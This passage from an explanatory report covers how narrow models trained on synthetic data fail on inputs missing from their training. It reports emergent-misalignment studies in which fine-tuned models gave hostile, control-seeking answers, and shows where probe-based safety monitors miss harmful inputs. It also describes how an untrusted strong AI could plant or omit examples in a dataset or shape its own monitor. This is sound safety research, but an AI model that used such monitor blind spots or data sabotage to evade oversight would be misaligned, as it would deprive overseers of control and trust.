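That exception helps reconcile the two results. The theorem by Hein and colleagues is about inputs that go increasingly far in some direction, like a temperature of 98.6 on a Celsius scale. The proof by Kang and colleagues covers inputs of limited size that lack the features the network responds to. A network can therefore become less confident on an unfamiliar input that contains little of what it has learned to use, and more confident on one that contains a great deal of it.

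On this reasoning, a small student trained from scratch on English would probably drift towards its constant answer on a message in Polish. But it could confidently label a discharge letter "urgent" if the letter mentions chest pain, bleeding and emergency surgery, even when all of them were months ago. A check for low confidence would be more likely to catch the Polish message than the letter.

### What earlier training adds

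Most students that handle text start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, which may include Polish, hospital letters and spelling mistakes. If the narrow training set lacks these, the student can still use what it learned from the earlier text.

The image experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest how much pretraining can help. They also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. These copies averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for the copies trained from scratch, though the difference in model size accounts for some of that gap. The pretrained copies still varied more on unfamiliar inputs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs, compared with 0.2 points or less on the standard test.

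Pretraining also makes the student's behaviour depend on decisions its developers did not make. Wen and colleagues chose two contrasting checkpoints of Olmo 3, one that generalised well on their artificial problems and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the better checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the other scored 29.8%. In a separate test of resistance to attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model, the better checkpoint scored 53% and the other 21%. A typical pair would differ less, because these two were picked for their contrast. The better checkpoint had seen less text, so a developer who simply took the latest version would have missed it.

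A pretrained language model can also write text unrelated to its task. The pharmacy can rule out irrelevant answers by having its software accept only "urgent" or "not urgent", but many student models have to write free text, such as a reply to a customer or a summary of a document. On an unfamiliar input, their output may reflect earlier training, the narrow training set, or an unintended combination of the two.

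### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. In one example of this type of data, the code copies a file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what someone fed up with their husband should do. On a selected set of questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

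A comparison set contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Training on that set did not produce the effect. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself, although both training sets were equally narrow.

Later experiments have produced the effect with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions from outside the training subjects, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned, respectively. The type of misalignment varies with the training set. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models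 trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. According to the paper, the reason for such broad effects is still contested, partly because each explanation is based on different models and data.

Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Other work has found misalignment in much smaller models. Differences in training data and in how researchers define consistent misalignment may explain much of the disagreement.

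### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

The most useful recent result for developers is that the spread follows a pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on either unsafe advice or excessive flattery. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, then measured how often each model showed the behaviour in its training subject and in other subjects. The two rates were related by:

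Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects, but were roughly the same across models and training settings.

Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time would then give unsafe answers about home repairs 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the home repair rate would be 34%, and if the medical rate were 97.7%, the home repair rate would be 58%.

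Mukherjee and colleagues found that shorter training mostly moves a model along the same line, so the behaviour spreads less mainly because the model has learned it less well. In the invented case, early stopping at a medical rate of 88%, a tenth lower, would cut the rate on repairs from 58% to 38%. This large reduction for a small loss fits the results in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but some misalignment would remain.

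Changing which layers were trained had a stronger effect. The slope β from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers near the input, and 0.37 when they trained only three near the output. Training later layers gave lower slopes for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and models were about as flattering in new subjects as in the one they had trained on.

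The line works less well for a model that was not used to fit it. Predictions for such a model explained a median of 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. For one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 for Olmo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. A developer would also need to think of at least one other subject and measure the behaviour there before using the formula.

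The starting model also matters. Wen and colleagues applied the same insecure-code training to many checkpoints from one pretraining run, which made some more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from the original model's internal activations, recorded before the narrow training. The starting model therefore seems to partly determine how the student responds to untested questions.

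### Harmless examples with unwanted effects

Most experiments on emergent misalignment use deliberately bad answers, but narrow data can have odd effects even when every example is harmless. Checking every label may therefore not prevent these effects. In later work, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began answering unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. They also trained a model on about 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, and the model took on his identity.

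Wen and colleagues put similar lists of facts in the prompt instead. Once the larger Olmo 3 had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, it could name the person about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of Hitler's doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Models can thus combine harmless details into a whole character, but how completely they do so varies erratically.

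*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) is more directly about coverage. Every training example was appropriate in its context, but the tests used another context in which the same behaviour would be wrong. After fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On physical safety, Llama models already did badly, and training added at most 6.3 percentage points.

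The pharmacy could make this mistake with a student that writes replies. Suppose that in every training conversation, a customer asks for their own list of medicines and the assistant supplies it. No conversation has a neighbour asking for the same list, so the student has no example showing that the answer depends on who is asking. A reviewer who checked the conversations one at a time would approve them all, because each reply is correct, and would miss the gap.

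A narrow training set can also affect how a model processes text unrelated to the task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few words of random web pages. The average difference in their internal activations indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified that difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

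The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, no example penalises a permanent shift towards finance. Removing the shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training set mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the models then learned the intended behaviour less well. The joke appeared only with deliberate amplification, so the traces are evidence that the model changed, but not that it visibly misbehaves in normal use.

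### One generator or several

Developers sometimes generate training data with several models, hoping that the models' biases will cancel out. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how this affects safety. They started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary questions with human-written answers, and had language models write new answers. Some training sets used answers from one model, and others used answers from four models of similar size. The questions stayed the same, so the experiment varied the outputs but not the input coverage.

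They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 on these sets, then sent them harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, designed to get past a model's safeguards. Another model graded each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe answer) to 5 (detailed help with something forbidden). The table gives the share of answers graded 4 or 5, which shows how often the safeguards failed badly but is not exactly 100% minus the refusal rate.

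| Who wrote the training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| People | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Four small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
| One medium model | not tested | 21.9% |
| Four medium models | not tested | 28.8% |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1% |
| Four large models | not tested | 50.8% |

Every training set made both models more likely to give seriously harmful answers, although the questions were ordinary. Using four generators instead of one reduced the harm when the generators were small and increased it when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model handles safety in its own way and that mixing them gives conflicting signals, but they did not test this. The four generators also differed in style and family, so the number of generators may not explain the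 results.

Without the jailbreak prompts, training on the model-written sets did little damage. The smaller Llama gave seriously harmful answers to 1.3% of plain harmful requests before training and to 2.1% or 3.9% afterwards. After training on answers written by people, it did so for 47.2%, although many of those answers were too garbled to be useful. A team that tested only plain requests would therefore have missed the failures that generated data caused under jailbreak prompts.

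The grades should be read with some caution because the grader, Llama 3.1 70B, was the original version of one of the tested models. Each result also comes from a single choice of generators. The reversal is still large enough to make "use more generators" poor advice on its own. A developer who fine-tunes a student on harmless examples should retest its refusals, including with prompts that look nothing like the training set.

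## When the narrow model guards against harm or works where errors injure people

Some narrow models flag dangerous conversations, block attacks on chatbots, or identify the patient who needs help first. Many of them are trained on synthetic data because harmful cases are rare and records of real ones are often private.

### Where the harmful inputs are

Dangerous inputs are often unusual. In the pharmacy example, pasted documents and messages in another language make up 10% of real messages and none of the synthetic set. Suppose that 20% of these missing kinds of message are urgent, compared with 2% of the covered kinds, because people tend to paste a discharge letter when they have just left hospital. In 1,000 messages, the missing kinds then contain 20 urgent messages (20% of 100) and the covered kinds contain 18 (2% of 900). The synthetic set therefore leaves out the kinds of message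 that account for 53% of urgent messages, even though they are only 10% of the total.

For a model that guards against harm, the 53% matters more, and it is harder to estimate because a random sample of 300 messages would include only about 11 urgent ones.

Misses are also hard to notice. If the student wrongly labels a message "urgent", the pharmacist reads it and sees the mistake, but a message wrongly labeled "not urgent" waits in the ordinary queue with nothing to mark it as an error. The problem is worse for a chatbot's monitor, because usually nobody reads the conversations it lets through. A team that retrains its model on corrected alarms will therefore collect plenty of false alarms and very few misses.

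### Writing examples of harm

Gaps can also arise because generators often refuse to write harmful requests. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes using a "helpful-only" model, one that does not refuse, to write dialogues about cybersecurity and chemical harm. The model first wrote 10 personas and 200 situations, half of which the monitor should block. It then wrote up to 15 dialogues for each combination of persona, situation and label.

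The resulting set has 53,333 dialogues but only 200 situations, or about 267 dialogues per situation. The prompts for personas and situations also included an instruction to avoid grey areas. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out requests that people would disagree about, which are probably the hardest for a monitor. The typos and ambiguous wording specified in later prompts may have restored some of the difficulty.

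A company could use a ready-made guard model instead, but *Fence* cites research by Huang and colleagues in which general-purpose safety models struggled to detect harm specific to one application. *BARRED* (2026) reports that small guard models trained only on synthetic examples were more accurate than both specialised guardrails and far larger general models. It also warns that synthetic datasets often fail to capture the full variance of a task. Both can be true because a model can have the best average accuracy and still miss a rare kind of harm.

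### A monitor trained on GPT-4o's messages

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well a monitor trained on generated text works on real text. They trained probes on a language model's internal activations to flag conversations where the model's answer could lead to serious harm.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages. When the researchers simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, particular words revealed the label. So they had it write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and type of user. It then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. The messages varied in tone and style, came in four languages, and ranged from about 20 to 200 words. The researchers discarded messages that GPT-4o rated as borderline or rated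 with low confidence, along with messages dominated by words that revealed the label.

The best probes had an average AUROC of about 0.92 across six test sets, five of them from real sources such as chatbot conversations and medical transcripts. A medium-sized language model used as the monitor performs comparably but needs about a million times as much computation. These results are good evidence that generated data can train a useful monitor, at least for a concept like high stakes, which transfers well between kinds of input.

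A deployed monitor also needs a cut-off score for raising an alarm. When the cut-off was set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

### False alarms and misses in a million conversations

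Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1% are high-stakes. The probe catches 4,300 of the 10,000 high-stakes conversations and misses 5,700. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,900 conversations, so only about 30% of its alarms are correct.

The test sets had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. The table applies the same two rates to a million conversations with different proportions of each.

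| High-stakes share | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test sets | 215,000 | 285,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 4,300 | 5,700 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 430 | 570 | 9,990 | 4% |

Balancing does not distort the AUROC or the 43%, because neither depends on how common high-stakes conversations are. But the share of alarms that were correct in the balanced test would be a badly misleading measure of the monitor.

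Removing ambiguous cases is a more serious problem. The researchers dropped test conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes or rated with low confidence. Real traffic includes such conversations, and the probe would probably do worse on them. If 50,000 of the million conversations were ambiguous and the probe flagged a tenth of them, reviewers would have 5,000 additional difficult cases to read.

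The 43% is also imprecise. In four of the six test sets, a false-alarm rate of 1% allows at most three false alarms, so one or two odd conversations could move the cut-off a long way. In practice, a team would also need labelled real conversations to set the cut-off, because a cut-off chosen on generated messages might produce far more or far fewer false alarms than expected.

GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data. If it fails to recognise a kind of danger, examples of that danger may be missing from the training set and mislabelled in the test set, and the score will not reflect this. People who labelled some of the conversations by hand mostly agreed with GPT-4o, so widespread errors are unlikely, but a small sample could easily miss a rare danger.

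Finding the misses takes a lot of reading. In the 1% case, 985,800 conversations raise no alarm, and about one in 173 of them is high-stakes. Someone who read 1,000 at random would find about six. In the 0.1% case, they would probably find one or none.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as the first stage of a larger system. If another model, rather than people, reviews the conversations the probe flags, a false-alarm rate of 20% may be acceptable, and the probe catches considerably more high-stakes conversations at that rate. In the example, about 198,000 low-stakes conversations would then go to the more expensive model. High-stakes conversations that the probe scores below the cut-off would still go unreviewed.

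### The same monitor on medical text

Three of the six test sets concern health, and their results differed greatly. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught a low share of high-stakes cases on every set except medical transcripts. A set of doctor-patient dialogues had only 86 test examples, 43 of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%.

On the third set, which concerns mental health, the probes were worse than nearly all the language models at ranking high-stakes cases. The probes' probability estimates were also unreliable. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know why.

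The training data did cover the subject. GPT-4o had written 442 messages about situations involving emotional or cognitive vulnerability, and more than 1,800 in a "vulnerable" tone. One possible explanation is that real people describe their mental state in ways GPT-4o did not imitate, much as the generated trauma photographs lacked the dirt and bad lighting of real ones. Another is that the labels are less reliable in this set. The result is probably not due to the researchers holding the set back during development, because the probes did very well on another set they had held back.

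The probe had also learned at least one shortcut despite the filtering. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency". False alarms like this waste a clinician's time, but the result on mental health messages is more worrying, because a health service might well want such a monitor for them. The tests used existing text and did not follow patients, so they do not show how many people such a monitor would help or harm.

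### Inputs longer than those in training

A gap in coverage can matter just as much when the training data come from several sources. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included examples chosen by security experts, real user traffic and synthetic conversations. The developers deliberately left out very long inputs because training on them is expensive. The harmful single requests in training had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless inputs in the test averaged more than 900,000.

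These are the results for four of the monitors:

| Monitor | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, no long inputs in training | 88% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Same probe, long inputs added | 1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| New probe design, no long inputs in training | 3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The standard probe missed 10% of short harmful inputs, so its failure on long ones was a sudden change in behaviour. The overall error barely reflects this failure because it combines nine kinds of test and gives a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting is sensible when attacks are very rare, but with this measure a monitor can miss almost nine in ten harmful inputs of one kind and still have an overall error of 3.5%. The probe also raised no false alarms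 on long inputs, which could be mistaken for success.

Adding long inputs to the training data fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. One new design closed most of the gap without them, so better coverage is not always the only remedy. Another caught every long harmful input but also flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. The researchers could tell the good design from the bad one only because they had tested both on long inputs.

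The long test inputs were artificial, so miss rates on real ones may differ. Google drew on the findings for the monitors it now uses in Gemini. Length is easy to think of and measure, and a team is less likely to test for differences nobody has thought of.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the training, validation and testing data of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. It must also take account of where and in what circumstances people will use the system. Providers have to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

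These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

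Article 10 covers both training and test data, and it makes no exception for synthetic data. If the pharmacy's student model counted as high-risk, its makers would struggle to defend training or testing it on synthetic data that omits the kinds of messages in which half of the urgent cases appear.

But the law gives no figure for "sufficiently". Standards may eventually make the term more precise. As of October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had appeared and the rest were still in development, according to an update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

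The amended Act also limits the use of real data to look for some gaps. Providers may process sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct harmful biases, but only if other data, including synthetic data, cannot do this effectively. A provider looking for groups of people missing from its generated data has a good argument that more generated data will not reveal them. It would still have to meet strict conditions on security, access and deletion.

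### Letting an untrusted AI write the dataset

One proposal in AI safety uses narrow student models to protect against a strong AI that its developer does not trust. A customer describes a task, and the developer has the strong AI write a dataset for it. People inspect the dataset, train a small model on it, test the model, and give the customer its code and weights (the trained parameters). The customer never interacts with the strong AI.

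The main advantage is that writing a dataset is a limited job that people can check before anyone relies on the result. If customers used the strong AI directly, it could produce something harmful at any time. But the proposal assumes that people can check the data, that the student learns only what the data contain, and that its makers can foresee how it will behave in use.

Reading all the data is feasible, since one person spending 30 seconds on each example could read 10,000 in about 83 hours. Reading only a sample takes less time but offers weak protection against sabotage. If the strong AI had planted 20 bad examples among the 10,000, someone who read 500 at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of them.

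If a dataset has no discharge letters, it looks the same whether the generator omitted them by accident or on purpose. Even a reviewer who reads the whole dataset needs real inputs or a good independent list of what to expect to notice the omission. The strong AI should not write the test set either, since it could leave the same inputs out of both.

Most current students start from a pretrained language model, so they bring knowledge that no reviewer of the new dataset has seen. Emergent misalignment is evidence that narrow training can also change their behaviour on unrelated subjects. Some traits can pass through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. They did not see this effect when the two models had different base models. The developer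 could therefore reduce the risk by starting from a model unrelated to the one that generated the data. Training from scratch would avoid inherited knowledge, but the resulting student could probably handle only simple tasks.

The student's behaviour is hardest to predict on inputs missing from its training data. Copies that agree in testing can disagree on those inputs, and performance can fall abruptly, as it did with the Gemini monitors. The student's outputs are much easier to limit, as the pharmacy can do by accepting only its two labels, but a student that writes free text or operates other software has no such limit.

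If the developer releases the weights, customers can keep using a faulty copy after the developer has found the fault, and the developer does not see the inputs on which the copy fails. Both problems are easier to manage when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

The proposal is therefore most convincing for a classifier whose mistakes do little damage and whose test inputs come from real use. It is least convincing for a monitor, particularly one that watches the strong AI itself, because the strong AI would then choose what its own monitor learns to recognise.

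### Gaps as a safeguard

Sometimes a gap in coverage is desirable. A developer who wants a small chemistry tutor that cannot explain how to make a toxin could train it from scratch on a strong model's answers, leaving out everything about toxins. Training a small model on a larger model's outputs is a form of distillation, and skills missing from those outputs may not reach the small model.

Leaving a skill out of a student model can be a stronger safeguard than training the model to refuse, because a prompt can't draw out knowledge the model never acquired. A model that has learned to refuse may still have the knowledge, and further training can weaken its refusals. Even fine-tuning on ordinary questions made Llama models more likely to give seriously harmful answers to jailbreak prompts.

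Leaving out examples to withhold a skill works only if the remaining examples do not teach it. Developers who want accuracy hope that training on some kinds of input will help with the kinds they left out, but here that transfer is a problem. Training on general chemistry, for example, may well teach a student model part of what its developers tried to withhold. A pretrained student may also have learned the skill before the developers chose any data.

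Someone who has the weights could also train the student on the missing material, so the gap protects only to the extent that this material is hard to obtain or learn. Before release, a developer can test how hard it is to learn by trying to teach the student a harmless stand-in for the withheld skill and measuring how much data that takes.

Leaving something out of a model's outputs is also different from leaving it out of the inputs the model learns to handle. The tutor's training data can omit instructions for making toxins but should still include requests for them from students, paired with replies that decline. Without those requests, the data doesn't show the tutor how to respond to them. A guard model needs such requests even more, because its job is to recognise them.

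## Ways to fill gaps and to handle the inputs still missed

Methods for filling gaps differ mainly in how much knowledge of real inputs they require. A team with no such knowledge can only prompt its generator for more variety. If it has real messages, it can use them to find out what is missing. No method fills every gap, so the student model also needs a safe way to handle kinds of input it wasn't trained on.

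### More variety without real inputs

An early remedy was to give the generator a list of attributes to vary. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues called their version AttrPrompt in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023). A language model suggests attributes for a task, such as the subtopic, length and style of a news article, and possible values for each. Software then picks a random value for each attribute and puts them all in the prompt. Classifiers trained on the resulting data did as well as those trained on data from simple prompts, at about 5% of the querying cost.

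Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, but none includes a value that nobody listed. If "pasted hospital letter" is missing from the list of formats, the pharmacy's generator will probably not write one. But a person can read the lists and notice the omission.

Diversity optimisation does not need a list. *VOYAGER* (Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues, 2025) rejects any generated example that adds too little variety to the set, measured by the determinant of a table of similarities between examples. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical examples, 0.19 when s is 0.9, and 1 for examples with nothing in common. If each example is an arrow in space, the square root of the determinant is the volume the arrows span, which is very small when they point in nearly the same direction.

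Comparing each new example with the whole dataset would be slow, so Voyager keeps ten varied examples as anchors. The generator writes ten examples at a time, and each one that adds enough volume joins both the dataset and the anchors. Voyager then cuts the anchors back to ten with a determinantal point process, a random draw in which a set's probability is proportional to its determinant. A language model also uses the rejected examples to rewrite the prompt, steering the generator away from similar ones.

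Voyager raised diversity by 1.5 to 3 times over common alternatives. For 500 school maths questions, the Vendi score was 3.0 with a plain prompt and 18.8 with Voyager. Having the generator list subtopics first gave 8.7, and telling it to be diverse lowered the score to 1.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 Voyager questions solved 45.7% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 35.7% for plain prompting. Voyager needed 793 model calls to write those questions, and plain prompting needed 100. Amballa and colleagues did not train a model on questions from the subtopic method, which might have achieved much of the gain with fewer model calls than Voyager.

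Increasing diversity doesn't necessarily increase coverage, because the determinant compares generated examples only with one another. Suppose the pharmacy's generator can write 50 equally different kinds of message, but customers send only four of them: the three kinds already covered and messages in another language. A training set spread evenly over all 50 kinds would raise the Vendi score from 1.8 to 50, but coverage only from 90% to 93%. Of the training messages, 92% would be of kinds customers never send, and clear questions would be 25 times as common in real use as in the training set.

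Voyager probably did well on school maths because the test problems are varied and the prompt described them accurately, which made much of the added variety relevant. With a pharmacy's generator, the same search might produce text very unlike anything customers write.

### When developers can list the causes of variation

Developers often know what makes one camera image or medical scan differ from another, so they can vary those causes at random, far beyond what is realistic. This is called domain randomisation. Tobin and colleagues used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017) to train a network to locate objects for a robot arm. Their simulator gave the objects and background random textures and varied the lighting and camera position. The network trained only on simulated images, but it located real objects to within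 about 1.5 centimetres.

SynthSeg, which Billot and colleagues developed, applies the idea to brain scans. Its task is segmentation, or labelling each point of a scan with the brain structure it belongs to. Scanners and settings produce very different images of the same brain, and a network trained on one type often fails on another. SynthSeg creates its training images in four steps:

1. The software takes a map of a brain in which every point already has a label, and randomly stretches and bends it.
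2. It gives each structure a random brightness, so fluid may be brighter than the surrounding tissue in one image and darker in the next.
3. It adds the uneven shading and noise that scanners produce.
4. It blurs the image to imitate a random resolution.

The labels are always correct because the image comes from the map. Many of the images don't look like any real scan, but the trained network worked on about 5,000 real scans of six types and ten resolutions without retraining.

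SynthSeg works where a program that prints random characters would not, because it randomises only what should not affect the answer. The shapes and positions of brain structures, which determine the labels, stay close to real anatomy. The network therefore learns to rely on shape and ignore brightness, and a real scan is one more variation in brightness. However, the method cannot supply missing anatomy. If none of the label maps includes a large tumour, none of the training images will either.

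A developer can also list the causes of some variation in text. The pharmacy could write a program that swaps letters, removes punctuation, or joins two questions into one message. That would help with misspelt fragments and double requests, but nobody can list everything a customer might ask or every way of asking it.

### Correcting the generator with a few real examples

A few hundred real messages can show a generator how customers write. In *Fence*, engineers at JPMorgan built guardrails for two of the bank's applications, a search engine for financial reports and a help chatbot. They gave a second model, the discriminator, pairs of one real and one generated message and asked it to identify the generated one and explain its choice. A third model used the explanations to improve the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeated.

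The engineers tested the guardrails only on real messages. Training on the corrected data instead of data from a single pass of the generator raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe messages) from 0.86 to 0.92 for attempts to override the search engine's instructions. For off-topic questions to the chatbot, it rose from 0.45 to 0.66. A model that labelled every message "safe" would have scored 0.44 on the off-topic test, so the student had learned almost nothing from the single-pass data.

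However, all the real examples given to the generator were harmless queries, so they showed how the bank's users write but not what an attacker would write. When the engineers tried to improve the discriminator's prompt, it drifted toward separating safe messages from harmful ones instead of real messages from generated ones, because every real message was safe and every generated one was harmful. The engineers therefore kept the prompt fixed.

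*BARRED*, from the company Plurai, needs only a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. A model lists the dimensions along which cases can vary and suggests values for each. The generator then writes a borderline case for a randomly chosen value and label. One model argues for the label to two judge models, and the software keeps the case only if both judges accept the label within two rounds. Otherwise the generator revises the case in response to the judges' objections.

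In one comparison on human-made test cases, a student trained on 1,000 of these examples was right 85% of the time, compared with 58% when the developers skipped the debate. This label checking helped, but it can also remove difficult inputs. For a policy about users who repeat the same message three times, the judges disagreed about a conversation with three closely related questions about a bet. The generator made the label clear by replacing one of the questions with an unrelated one, which removed the borderline case.

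Accuracy rose as the developers used more values from the lists, though with diminishing returns. But the lists came from a model, and for two of the four tasks the starting examples did too, so those two used no real inputs. Synthetic tests also tended to overstate the students' accuracy. The best student scored 99% on synthetic health questions and 89% on the human-curated ones.

### Apple's adversarially trained guardrail

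In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues tried several of these ideas at Apple on a classifier with only 300 million parameters. The table shows the classifier's results on ToxicChat, a dataset of real prompts to a chatbot. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. F1 also depends on the cut-off for calling a prompt unsafe.

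| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat with 100,000 generated prompts | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| ToxicChat with 1 million generated prompts | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Generated prompts filtered for similarity to real ones | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Three public datasets, cleaned | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| The three datasets and 10,000 prompts from a generator tuned on hard examples | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| The same, after the generator also had reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.78 |
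| The same, after a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Adding ten times as many generated prompts made a classifier worse, but keeping only the ones whose embeddings were close to those of real prompts made it much better. Such filters can also narrow coverage. This one was tested on the same dataset that supplied its real reference prompts, which is the most favourable case.

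For the adversarial part, Ilin and colleagues found the training examples the classifier handled badly. They discarded the worst 20% as probable errors, which may also have removed some rare but valid kinds of prompt. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the remaining hard examples and had it write new ones. Training the classifier on the new examples improved its ranking but lowered its F1, which suggests the cut-off no longer suited the data. A few labelled real prompts would be enough to choose a new cut-off.

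Reinforcement learning went wrong because it rewarded the generator whenever the classifier's answer disagreed with the intended label. A mislabeled prompt earned the same reward as a difficult one, so the generator soon learned to write safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, and vice versa.

The classifier still did poorly on a separate OpenAI test set, with an F1 of about 0.6 compared with 0.81 for an earlier system. Ilin and colleagues suspect that the test set includes kinds of unsafe content missing from their training data. Adding hard examples of the kinds already covered would not fill that gap.

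### Choosing examples for what they add

A filter based only on similarity to real inputs may keep selecting the most common kind of input. Training-Aware Target Coverage, a method from Ba and colleagues, accounts for what each synthetic example would add to the existing data. It requires a model trained on real examples, a separate set of labelled real examples called the probe, and a pool of synthetic candidates.

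The software first estimates how much one training step on each candidate would reduce the model's loss on the probe:

h = −g·Δ − ½ Δ·HΔ

Here Δ is the step's change to the model's parameters, g is the gradient of the probe loss (how fast the loss changes with each parameter), and H describes the loss's curvature. A candidate with a wrong label tends to move the parameters in the wrong direction, which lowers h.

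The software then builds the training set one example at a time. For its s-th choice, it takes the 2s candidates with the highest h, leaves out those it has already chosen, and picks the one that adds the most coverage. The first choice is between the top two candidates, and the 128th is from the top 256.

The coverage formula is simple if every kind of pharmacy message has its own independent feature:

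coverage gain = P(c) / (m(m + 1))

P(c) is the kind's share of the probe, and m is the number of examples of that kind in the training data plus a small constant, here 1. Suppose the training data has 50 double requests and no pasted documents or messages in another language. Another double request would add 0.15 / (51 × 52), or about 0.00006. A pasted document would add 0.07 / 2, or 0.035, and a message in another language would add 0.015. If all three are on the shortlist, the software picks the pasted document. A second pasted document would add only 0.012, so the software picks the message in another language next.

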